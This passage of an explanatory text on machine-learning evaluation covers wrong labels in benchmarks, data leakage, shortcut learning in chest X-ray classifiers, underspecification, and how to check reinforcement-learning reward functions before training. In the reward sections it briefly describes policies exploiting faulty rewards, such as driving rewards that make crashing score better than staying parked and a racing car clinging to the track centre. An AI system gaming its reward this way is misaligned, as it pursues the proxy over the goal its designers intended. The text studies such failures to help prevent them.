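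Ranking by loss does not show how many labels are wrong, or where to stop checking. Confident learning, which the paper *Confident Learning* (2019) introduced, estimates the number as well:

1. Obtain predictions for every example from models that did not train on it, as before.
2. For each class, average the probability that the model gives to that class over the examples labeled with it. This average is the class's threshold.
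3. For each example, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold. If there are several, take the most probable.
4. Count how often examples with label *i* fall into class *j*, and scale the counts to match the number of examples with each label. The counts where *i* and *j* differ give the estimated number of wrong labels.
5. Flag that many examples, starting with those whose label has the lowest probability relative to the best alternative.

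Suppose the thresholds are 0.97 for "good" and 0.60 for "defective". A part labeled good with a 0.65 probability of being defective counts as a likely error, but a part labeled defective with a 0.90 probability of being good does not, because models routinely give good parts higher probabilities. Separate thresholds keep the check from flagging too many parts labeled defective just because good parts are more common.

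Confident learning can estimate the share of wrong labels in a dataset fairly closely. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports a test on a set of small images in which 41.3% of the labels were wrong. The method estimated 34.7%, and 84% of the labels it flagged were wrong. On another set, it estimated 4.1% when the true figure was 5.2%.

### Wrong labels in standard test sets

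Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used confident learning to flag likely label errors in ten widely used datasets of images, text and sound. Five online workers checked each flagged example, or only a sample in the two largest datasets, and confirmed about half of the suspected errors. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for quick sketches.

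Correcting the labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet classifiers, but it changed their ranking a lot on the images that had been mislabeled and now had a clear correct label. NASNet, a large network, ranked first on these images by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a small network, moved from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues argue that larger networks learn to reproduce systematic labeling mistakes. They calculate that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if such images made up about 9% of the test set instead of 2.9%.

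That calculation may exaggerate the advantage of small networks. The team found the errors using a ResNet-50, and an image counted as correctable only if workers accepted the label that the ResNet-50 predicted. This selection favours networks that make similar predictions, and ResNet-18 has a similar architecture.

Later work on ImageNet still supports the general argument. Volkov and colleagues found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. On their new labels, three multimodal language models, which interpret images as well as text, scored between five and six percentage points higher. Classifiers trained on ImageNet's own labels gained at most 1.2 points, which suggests that their original scores had counted reproduced labeling mistakes as correct answers. On the tobacco documents, the best reported model also matches 98.8% of the test labels even though about 9% of them are plainly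 wrong, so it must be reproducing a wrong label on more than 7% of the pages.

Rankings can also change when the test set's labels leave out objects. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had at least 11 people judge each object in four image collections. This added 40% more objects to the original labels in COCO, a set of everyday scenes, and 60% more in KITTI, a set of street scenes. Most of the added objects were small or lay in areas that the original labelers had deliberately ignored. The order of the detectors stayed largely the same on three of the sets, but on KITTI a general-purpose detector rose from fourth of six to first. The average precision of three detectors trained on KITTI's original labels fell from 65–79% to about 27%, because they had learned to leave out the kinds of objects that those labels left out.

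Test sets for language models, including those for coding agents, have similar problems. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 2,500 expert-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam. They approved 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Not every revision corrected a wrong answer, since some repaired worked solutions. Eight models scored seven to ten percentage points higher on average after the revision. Experts made the final decisions about which questions were faulty, but model answers were part of the evidence, which may have favoured the models a little. A separate review in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found wrong or physically impossible reference answers in 16 of 99 physics questions from the same exam.

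Some of these faults come from models that helped write the answers. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), an automated check flagged 26.6% of 1,047 medical calculations as likely errors. In one of them, GPT-4 seems to have confused haemoglobin with albumin when extracting values from a patient's notes.

Wrong labels can make models look better as well as worse. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned up examples from 15 popular tests and found that leading models of the time still failed some primary-school arithmetic problems, which noise in the original labels had hidden. Examples that models get wrong may also be mislabelled rather than difficult. Researchers often build harder tests from such examples, but Guo found that 61% of the ImageNet images that all 66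 classifiers missed had wrong labels.

### When the model shares its labelers' mistakes

A model trained on wrong labels may learn to make the same mistakes, and these methods will then not flag them. This problem can be serious. Larson and Leach ran confident learning with 11 different models on test pages from the tobacco documents, which people had already checked. It estimated that 2% to 6% of the labels were wrong or doubtful, while the reviewers had found 11.8%. The flagged pages contained only 10.5% to 22.8% of the labels the reviewers had found, and the most accurate model found the fewest.

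The method works best when mistakes are scattered, because the model then learns the correct pattern from the other examples. In the tobacco documents, the mistakes were consistent. For instance, 375 pages containing only a notice that an image is not available online are labeled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers trained on the original labels classified every such page in the test set as an advertisement, including the 11 that had other labels.

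The flags were still useful for deciding what to check first, since 40% to 57% of the flagged labels were wrong or doubtful. A simpler rule, which flags every page where the prediction differs from the label, found more of them (23.5% to 38.4%) with similar precision. But neither method can show that the remaining labels are correct or detect a badly chosen proxy. In the health-spending case, the program would have been biased even if every recorded cost had been accurate.

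A model with a different background may miss different errors. Volkov and colleagues describe an earlier test on difficult images where GPT-4o, a multimodal model, disagreed with trained labelers, who accepted or incorporated its answer in about half of the cases. But suggestions can sway people. When Penquitt and colleagues showed labelers a proposed class for kitchen objects, its share of the answers rose by 17 percentage points. Reviewers should therefore judge a flagged example before they see the model's prediction.

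The most direct check is to have people examine a random sample of the labels that the model did not flag. Northcutt and colleagues had experts do this for ImageNet and found that 16% of the unflagged labels were wrong, which raised their estimate of the error rate for the whole set from 6% to nearly 20%. More than half of those errors were on images that fitted two labels equally well. Without such images, the error rate based on the experts' figures is about 9%, not far from the 12% that Volkov and colleagues later found by relabeling everything.

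If 300 randomly chosen labels all prove correct, the true error rate is probably below 1%, but that may not be good enough when defects are rare. In the parts example, 10 defective parts are hidden among the 9,811 labeled good, and a random sample of 300 has about a three in four chance of containing none of them. Rechecking all 189 parts labeled defective takes less work than checking that sample and would find 99 of the 109 wrong labels. To find the other 10, the factory would have to search the parts labeled good with the help of a model, or wait for the defects to show up in use.

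## Test sets that predict performance in use

Even with correct labels, a test set drawn at random from the collected data cannot reveal a distribution shift. Its results therefore do not show how well the model will perform on next month's parts, or at a hospital that supplied none of the data.

### Splitting the data

A better method is to identify what will be new when the system is in use and hold out whole units of that kind for testing.

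| What will be new | What to hold out | What a random split leaves in both parts |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | All images of some patients | Anatomy peculiar to one person |
| Hospitals or factories | All data from some sites | A site's markers and image processing |
| Machines | All data from some scanners or production lines | A machine's noise and colour balance |
| Future cases | Everything after a certain date | Conditions particular to one week or season |

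The split into training and test sets has to come before any step that turns one example into several. A CT scan, for instance, consists of many slices, and shuffling the slices before the split puts neighbouring slices of the same lung into both sets.

Testing a model on ten thousand images from one outside hospital measures its performance there precisely, but gives little idea of how much performance varies between hospitals. A team with data from five hospitals can train a model on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat this until each hospital has been the test site. The spread of the five scores gives a rough idea of what to expect at a sixth.

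The team also needs a final test set that nobody uses until the model, the preprocessing and the alarm threshold are fixed. Suppose a team compares 20 versions of a model on 500 test images, and all of them have a true accuracy of 90% and make mistakes independently of each other. The best version will score about 92.5% by luck. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, a review of models for COVID-19 lung images, warn that researchers who compete on one public dataset can overfit to it together, even if each team is careful.

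Average accuracy can hide poor performance on one group of examples. If a model is right on 97% of 950 ordinary parts and 60% of 50 parts from a new machine, its overall accuracy is still 95%. The team should choose the important groups before testing and report the number of examples beside each result, because scores for small groups are unreliable.

The last precaution is to compare the model with a simple baseline, such as a constant answer, a formula with a few variables or the system already in use. If the baseline scores nearly as well, the model may add little, or the test may measure something other than the intended skill.

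### Leakage

Leakage is information in the training or test data that would not be available in use and that inflates the score. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, distinguish eight forms:

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| No separate test set | Scoring a model on its own training data |
| Joint preprocessing | Duplicating rare examples before the split, so that copies land on both sides |
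| Joint selection of inputs | Choosing variables by how well they predict the label in all the data, including the test set |
| Duplicates | Merging two collections that contain the same images |
| Illegitimate inputs | Using a patient's blood-pressure drugs to predict high blood pressure |
| Leakage over time | Training on data from after the test period |
| Dependent examples | Putting tissue images from one patient in both sets |
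| Biased test sample | Leaving out borderline cases of autism, which are often the hardest to diagnose |

The last form stretches the usual meaning of leakage, because the model receives no forbidden information. Kapoor and Narayanan include it because, like the other forms, it produces test scores that the model will not reach on the population of interest.

Illegitimate inputs are the hardest to find automatically. A program can search for duplicate images, but only someone who knows the clinic can tell whether a drug appears in the record before or after the diagnosis. One useful test is to write down when each input's value becomes known and whether that is before the system must make its prediction.

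Kapoor and Narayanan surveyed reviews in which researchers had found errors in their own field's use of machine learning. Their 2023 paper listed 294 affected papers in 17 fields. By its May 2024 update, their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 reviews covering 648 affected papers in 30 fields. All the reviews reported leakage.

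These counts don't show how common leakage is across all research, because the list includes only reviews that found errors. The share of papers with errors varies widely between reviews, from 18 of 122 in one on brain imaging to 156 of 171 in one on law and all 17 in one on satellite images. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* suggests that the total is a vast underestimate, and that medicine dominates the list because medical researchers check earlier work more often. Many reviewers also read only the papers, not the code, so they would have missed some errors. *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* that was cited more than 600 times before anyone found its leakage.

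Research on civil war prediction shows why reading the code matters. Several papers had reported that complex models predict civil wars much better than logistic regression, a decades-old method that adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability. According to *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning*, 12 papers on the topic had shared their complete code and data. The four that claimed an advantage for complex models all contained leakage, and the investigators found no errors in the other eight. None of the four errors was visible in the text. Some of the papers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, and one had used proxies for the outcome as inputs. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantially better than logistic regression.

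The survey covers scientific research, where the test score is often the only evidence. A company can also release a model on a small scale and see whether it performs as expected. That catches many leaks, but it takes time and exposes some users to any faults in the model.

### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the collected data but not in the conditions of use. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied this problem in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. About a third of the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

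The team trained networks on one or both of the first two sources, keeping all of each patient's images in the same part of the split. It measured the networks by AUC, the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than one without.

| Training data | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Both tests pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
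| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on X-rays from both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled test, far above its score at either hospital separately. In nearly three quarters of the pooled test's comparisons between an X-ray with pneumonia and one without, the first came from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH. A network can get those right by recognising the hospital. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861.

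A network trained to recognise which hospital an image came from correctly identified more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. The metal markers that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right were a strong clue, but most regions of the image were enough on their own. Another network distinguished images from Mount Sinai's emergency department from those taken on its wards without error. The researchers later found that the two used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the hospital stored the emergency images with light and dark reversed. Because pneumonia was also more common on the wards, even a network trained and tested only at Mount Sinai could use an image's origin to help predict the disease.

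Zech and colleagues tested whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible by building training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and varying only how the pneumonia cases were divided between them. With equal rates, the AUC was 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 in Indiana. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, it rose to 0.899 on the pooled test and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The rise is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut, but the fall is less certain because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia.

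The main problem was that the test greatly overstated the original network's performance. Training on both hospitals did not clearly harm the network itself, which scored highest of the three in Indiana.

X-ray classifiers for COVID-19 had a more extreme version of this problem. Many developers took X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of uninfected people from another, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this approach with 408 COVID-19 images, mostly from publications and websites, and 112,120 earlier images from NIH. Their networks did very well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images,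 where both groups came from one region, also did badly on the first collection.

DeGrave and colleagues then looked for the cause. Simpler networks had the same problem, as did networks tested only on infected patients whose X-rays showed signs of the disease. Maps of the pixels that most affected the output highlighted the lungs, but also left-right markers, arrows and image edges. To confirm that the markers mattered, the researchers swapped them between an image with COVID-19 and one without. In the uninfected patient's image, the swap multiplied the odds the network gave for COVID-19 by about a million, far more than swapping random patches of the same size did.

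Testing a model on data from other hospitals can also miss some shortcuts. The networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at both familiar and new hospitals. If sicker patients everywhere have their X-rays taken lying or sitting in bed, a network that detects the bedside view will pass the test without detecting the disease. DeGrave and colleagues therefore recommend also examining what the model relies on. They built their own networks from published descriptions because developers rarely released the trained models, so the results show what the common method produces rather than how any particular product behaves. In an interview with Physics World, *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they advised that each hospital supply both positive and negative cases.

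Roberts and colleagues examined the wider literature on COVID-19 imaging. They found 2,212 papers from January to October 2020, kept 320 after screening and judged 62 of these documented well enough for a detailed review. None of the models in those papers was fit for clinical use. Forty-eight of the 62 papers tested only on data from the same source as the training data, and one of the 13 that reported an outside test had used the same images for training. Sixteen used a collection of pneumonia X-rays from children aged one to five as the comparison group for COVID-19 patients, most of them adults, so a model could score well by telling children from adults. They also cite an experiment in which researchers blanked out the lungs in the images and a network still detected COVID-19 with an AUC of 0.68.

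The verdict applies to papers written in 2020, when researchers worked in a hurry with whatever images they could find, but the underlying problem has outlasted the pandemic. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares several network designs across large public X-ray collections. The models all did well on the collection they were trained on and poorly on the others, where they usually still caught most disease but raised many more false alarms. The choice of dataset mattered more than the design. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) describes a shortcut that also appears in newer models trained on images and text. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, and models learn to detect the drain instead of the collapse. Such a model can do well on stored images but miss the untreated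 patients who most need a diagnosis.

*RoentMod* (2025) describes a program that adds a single disease to a real X-ray and leaves the rest unchanged, so researchers can see whether a model wrongly reports other diseases too. Training on the edited images removed most of these errors, but it also made the model tend to overlook a disease when another was present, because each edit added only one. Models trained on much larger collections still did better than this model on data from other hospitals.

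### Equal scores, different behaviour

Even when the data has no flaws, a test score may not predict how a model behaves in use. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. The model a team gets can depend on the random seed, which is the number that sets the network's starting values and the order of its training examples.

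D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test images, their average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary images did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated ones, so choosing the copy with the best ordinary score would not have guaranteed a robust one.

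Ten copies of a network for diabetic eye disease also scored about equally on the standard test, but their AUC varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Two copies whose predicted probabilities matched on the four familiar camera types gave clearly different probabilities on the fifth. A skin-disease network's accuracy on one skin type seemed to depend on the random seed, though the researchers describe that analysis as exploratory.

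This differs from the hospital shortcut, where recognising the source improved the test score and training therefore favoured it. Here the data does not favour one solution over another. In both cases the team has to test the required behaviour directly, and D'Amour and colleagues describe three ways to do so:

- Score important subgroups separately, as with the skin types.
- Score the model on data that differs in a known way, such as images from a new camera.
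- Change one feature of an input and check that the output responds as it should, as in the experiment with swapped markers.

A team can train several copies of a model, run these tests on all of them and choose the one that does best. It then needs fresh data for the final score, because the tests it used to choose the copy no longer give an unbiased score.

### From test scores to alarms and failures

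Two figures describe a detector at a given threshold. Sensitivity is the share of positive cases it catches, and specificity is the share of negative cases it correctly leaves alone. Neither gives the probability that an alarm is right, which also depends on the base rate *b*, the share of cases that are positive:

share of alarms that are right = sensitivity × *b* / [sensitivity × *b* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *b*)]

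Take a detector with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and 1,000 cases:

| | Half are positive | 2% are positive |
|---|---|---|
| Positive cases | 500 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 450 | 18 |
| False alarms | 25 | 49 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 95% | 27% |

Developers often balance their test sets because rare cases are expensive to collect. A balanced set can measure sensitivity and specificity, but to estimate precision in use (the share of positive predictions that are correct), the team must combine those two measures with the base rate expected in use.

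In the pneumonia study, with thresholds set to catch 95% of cases, 49% of the alarms from the network trained on data from both hospitals were correct at Mount Sinai, compared with 1.5% at NIH. Nearly all of this difference comes from the lower base rate of pneumonia at NIH. Specificity was also lower there, at 23% instead of 45%, but even with Mount Sinai's specificity, only about 2% of the NIH alarms would have been correct. Zech and colleagues set each threshold using the test images themselves, which a new hospital could not do without first labeling cases of its own.

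A different calculation applies when a test finds no failures at all. The chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, as with the rare video frames, but *p* is now the true failure rate and *n* the number of independent trials. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If a system has no failures in *n* trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. For the Bosch station's defective needles, the bound is 3/104, the 3% given earlier. To support a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000, a team needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

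To bound the failure rate in use, test trials must be independent and resemble the conditions of use. If a model makes no errors on 300 independent images, its failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. If the images come from only 30 patients and failures depend mainly on the patient, the bound is closer to 10%, because there are effectively about 30 independent trials. Tests in dry weather don't bound the failure rate in rain, however many the system passes.

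### What stored data cannot show

An offline evaluation scores a model's outputs, but how well the model works in use depends on what people do with those outputs. Operators at the cooker-hood factory looked at the product much less once the detector was running, and no test on stored photographs could have predicted that. Staff may also start to ignore a detector if three of every four alarms are false.

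Stored data also comes from a workflow that did not include the model. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer network that relied on the ink doctors draw around suspicious spots. The ink was in the stored photographs because doctors had already judged the spots suspicious. A network meant to help with that judgement would have to work on spots that no one had marked yet.

A system in use can change the data collected later. If a hospital orders further tests only for patients the model flags, the patients it misses may never get a diagnosis, and later records will make the model look more accurate than it is. Retraining on those records can reinforce the error.

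A team can reduce uncertainty about how a model will perform in use by first running it on live inputs without showing anyone the outputs. This tests the model with the live data supply and under current conditions, but not its effect on people. To measure that effect, the team has to let the model influence decisions and compare the outcomes with those of the old way of working, through an A/B test or, in medicine, a prospective trial.

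## Writing a reward function and checking it before training

A reward function can be a poor proxy for the real goal, just as a label can. A rising return during training will not reveal the problem, because the return is calculated from that same reward function. But a reward function is a formula, so its designers can calculate how it scores good and bad behaviour before training.

### Turning several goals into one number

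A delivery van should arrive on time, use little fuel and hit nothing, but a reinforcement learning algorithm needs a single number to maximise. Designers usually add the goals up:

reward = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + *w*₃*f*₃ + …

Each *f* measures one thing, such as minutes of delay, and each weight *w* sets how much it counts. The weights act as exchange rates. If the reward falls by 1 point for each minute of delay and by 5 for each litre of fuel, the policy will burn an extra litre whenever that saves more than five minutes. A weighted sum suits goals that people are willing to trade against each other, and it works with any reinforcement learning algorithm. It suits safety less well, because enough saved minutes can outweigh the penalty for a collision.

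A hard limit removes unacceptable actions from the policy's choices, as in the cooling controller that discards actions it predicts will break an operating limit. Operators can often state such limits because they already run the plant by them, and the limits apply both during and after learning. However, an action can still break a limit if the system mispredicts its effect. The system also needs a fallback for when no action appears to satisfy every limit.

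A constraint puts a limit on a total or an average instead of on single actions:

maximise expected return, subject to expected cost ≤ *d*

The cost might be the number of minutes per week that a machine runs too hot, and *d* the maximum that the operator will accept. One common method subtracts the cost from the reward with a weight, raising the weight while the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it when the policy is below it. Designers therefore don't have to choose the weight themselves, only the limit. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) uses costs that equal 1 when an event occurs and 0 otherwise, so *d* is the share of the time in which the event may occur. Such a constraint holds only on average, and only once training has succeeded, so it cannot replace a hard limit where a single violation could kill someone.

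### Why weights are hard to state

Operators rarely know how much of one outcome they would trade for another. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, tried to write down some of the reward terms for a driverless taxi and had difficulty with each. Breaking the law can lead to fines, lost time or prison, which have no common unit. Money could serve as one, and governments already use it for some of the hardest cases. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million. The fear a passenger feels when the car brakes late is harder to price.

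Even progress towards the destination is hard to measure. If the reward is the share of the route covered, a taxi that always stops halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, though most passengers would much prefer the second.

Changing reward weights to fix a robot's behaviour in one environment can also break it in the next, as Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) describe in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*. The researchers asked people to choose weights either for all the environments at once or for each one separately. In the separate version, a program then inferred a common reward by assuming that each set of weights had produced good behaviour in its own environment. Across a grid world and a robot arm task, designing separately took 51.4% less time, and the gap between the resulting behaviour and the best possible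 in new environments was 69.8% smaller. The advantage was greatest when each environment contained only some of the features that needed weights. In the grid world, participants could see the correct path and only had to find weights that reproduced it, which made the task easier than real design work.

### The crash rates that driving rewards accept

Suppose a reward function gives a car +1 for each kilometre and −100 for each crash. A car that crashes once every *D* kilometres scores *D* − 100 points over that distance, while a parked car scores 0. Driving therefore scores higher than parking if the car crashes less than once per 100 km.

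People drive far more safely than that. Based on comparisons by Knox and colleagues, a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 has roughly one police-reported crash per 2,000 km. They assume that alcohol multiplies the risk by 37, so a sober driver in this age group, which crashes most often, has about one per 75,000 km. Under the example reward, a car that crashes 750 times as often as a sober teenager would therefore be acceptable. The penalty would have to be about 75,000 points to require the teenager's level of safety.

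Knox and colleagues applied this kind of check to published research. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten in detail, mostly with help from the papers' authors. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the return from a successful trip, from a trip that ends in a crash halfway, and from staying parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher return than staying parked. They report that one of them added 1 point for each metre of progress and subtracted 0.00002 for total collision damage.

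The other two ranked the three outcomes correctly but accepted very high risks. One was for crossing a road junction. A successful crossing earned 0.8 points, a crash cost 10.1, and waiting until time ran out cost 1. If *p* is the share of attempts that succeed, driving and waiting score equally when

0.8*p* − 10.1(1 − *p*) = −1

which gives *p* = 0.835, or about five successful crossings for each crash. Since a crossing is about 20 metres long, the car could crash every 110 metres and still do as well as by waiting. The most cautious of the nine rewards accepted a crash every 1.02 km.

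These figures depend on assumptions, such as a one-kilometre trip when a paper gave no length. One of the nine tasks was also a racing game. One argument for small penalties is that a policy crashes often early in training, so a realistic penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that designers can start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the policy improves, or begin with a policy that already drives fairly well. Designers need to know the true value in both cases.

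Their full list has eight checks:

| Question | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|
| Does the reward pay for a style of driving instead of results? | 13 of 19 clearly did, for instance by rewarding overtaking |
| Does it rank outcomes as people would? | 7 of 9 ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Does it accept too much risk? | The other 2 accepted a crash every 0.11 km and 1.02 km |
| Do trained policies exploit a loophole? | No blatant cases, but one racing car clung to the centre of the track |
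| Does it leave out something important? | A possible example is passenger comfort |
| Does it count something twice? | A possible example is a crash penalty plus a repair bill |
| Did the designers tune it by watching what policies learned? | All 8 teams that described their process did |
| Does the paper describe the task completely? | 9 of 10 did not |

A bad answer to any of the first four questions means the reward is faulty, while a bad answer to any of the others is only a reason to suspect a fault. Rewarding a style of driving is a form of reward shaping, which can speed up learning but can also change which policy scores best.

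The calculations leave out discounting, which can weaken a penalty further. *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a set of lecture slides by Knox, lists discounting among the causes of misalignment. Several of the driving papers used a discount factor of 0.99 and steps of a tenth of a second. With those settings, a crash one minute ahead counts for 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or 0.24%, of its full penalty.

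### Designing by trial and error

Most designers tune a reward by training a policy, watching what it does, changing the reward and trying again. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92% had designed their latest reward this way.

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, design a reward for a small task. A simulated animal lives on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It becomes thirsty at random and cannot eat while thirsty. The goal is to keep it fed for as many of 200 steps as possible. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not thirsty.

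Even so, 53% of the participants submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong for some placements of the food and water. The most common reason was that they rated how good each state was and forgot that rewards add up. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and −1 for being both. The best policy under that reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, which earns 0.3 points at most steps and avoids long walks while hungry and thirsty. Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate.

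Tuning a reward by trial and error also fits it to the algorithm used in the trials. Booth and colleagues trained four algorithms on 107 of the participants' rewards and, for each algorithm, ranked the rewards by how long the animal stayed fed. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. Tau ranged from −0.08 to 0.25 between pairs of algorithms. With one reward, the animal was fed for 232,055 of a million training steps under one algorithm and 107 under another. The researchers chose this example because it was extreme, but in 30 further runs the averages were still about 139,000 and 15,000.

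They also report that 68% of the 22 participants they could assess had overfitted their reward. This figure is less convincing because it counts anyone who had tried an earlier reward that did much better than the final one under at least one of three standard algorithms. Some of those participants may simply have chosen a worse reward. Even so, after changing the algorithm or its settings, a team should test the reward again and judge the results by a separate measure of the task.

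The reward is only one part of how engineers formulate a problem. In *The Crucial Role of Problem Formulation in Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, Schäfer and colleagues (2025) worked with a laboratory device that behaves like a helicopter tilting about a single axis. Small changes to the formulation made training faster and more reliable in simulation, and they then trained a controller directly on the device. A comparison of two rewards should therefore keep the rest of the formulation fixed.

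### A reward for keeping balloons in place

Alphabet's Loon project used balloons in the stratosphere to provide internet access. A balloon has no engine to push it sideways, so its controller can only move it up or down to catch a different wind. *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the measure of success as the share of time the balloon spends within 50 km of a ground station.

Bellemare, Candido and colleagues (2020), in *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning*, did not use that measure directly as the reward. Apart from a reduction for using scarce power, the reward at a distance of *d* kilometres was

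1, if *d* ≤ 50

0.4 × 2^(−(*d* − 50)/100), if *d* > 50

The reward drops from 1 to 0.4 at the edge of the circle and then halves every 100 km, to 0.2 at 150 km and 0.1 at 250 km. This gradual decline rewards the learner for bringing the balloon closer even when it is far away. If the reward were zero outside the circle, drifting from 300 km to 100 km would earn nothing until the balloon got back inside the circle.

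The sudden drop in reward makes it worthwhile to get inside the circle. Without it, a balloon that hovered just out of range at 51 km all day would earn an average of 0.99, while one that spent half the day in range and the other half at 150 km would earn 0.75. With the drop, the averages are 0.40 and 0.60, so the balloon that spent time in range earns more, as it should.

The reward still doesn't match the measure of success in every case. A balloon that spends 30% of its time in range and the rest 350 km away earns an average reward of 0.34, less than the one that hovers just outside the range. Whether this is a fault depends on how useful a balloon is at 51 km, which is for the people who run the service to judge.

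In simulation, the learned controller kept balloons in range 55.1% of the time, compared with 40.5% for Loon's earlier controller, according to figures AI Business quotes from the *Nature* paper. The difference is about three and a half hours a day. Other missions may need different reward formulas. For short flights, *Seasonal Station-Keeping of Short Duration High Altitude Balloons using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) got its best simulated results with a reward that added a smaller inner circle. A reward based on plain distance did about as well as Loon's.

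Even with a good reward, reinforcement learning may not be the best method for the task. *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a planner that calculates a balloon's route from models of the wind and the balloon. The planner kept the balloon in range for 24% more time than a leading learned controller did, and it needed no training beforehand.

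### A cost for sending too many reminders

The Loon controller could learn from the long-term results of its actions. Some projects need a simpler learner, and the reward then has to make up for what the learner leaves out. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, designed a phone app that decides twice a day whether to send a message encouraging its user to brush their teeth. They planned a trial with about 72 people over 70 days. The score for each brushing session is

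*Q* = min(*B* − *P*, 180)

where *B* is the number of seconds of brushing and *P* the number of seconds with too much pressure. The cap at 180 keeps the app from encouraging people to brush for too long.

With so little noisy data per person, the team chose a bandit algorithm, a simple kind of reinforcement learning that considers only the immediate reward. The team believed that a message can only help or do nothing at the next brushing session, so a bandit has no reason to hold one back. But people who get too many messages start to ignore them. The team therefore trained the algorithm on *Q* − *C*, where the cost *C* applies only when the app sends a message:

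- *C* includes an amount ξ₁ if the user has been brushing well (a recent average *Q* above 111) and has received messages at more than about half of the recent opportunities.
- It includes a further amount ξ₂ if the user has received messages at more than about 80% of them, however well they brush.

The averages cover the past 14 decisions, or one week, and recent decisions count more. Suppose a message would add 10 seconds of good brushing today, but the user has received nearly every possible message this week. If ξ₂ is 20, sending another has a net value of −10, so the algorithm will tend to wait. Without the penalty, it would tend to send the message.

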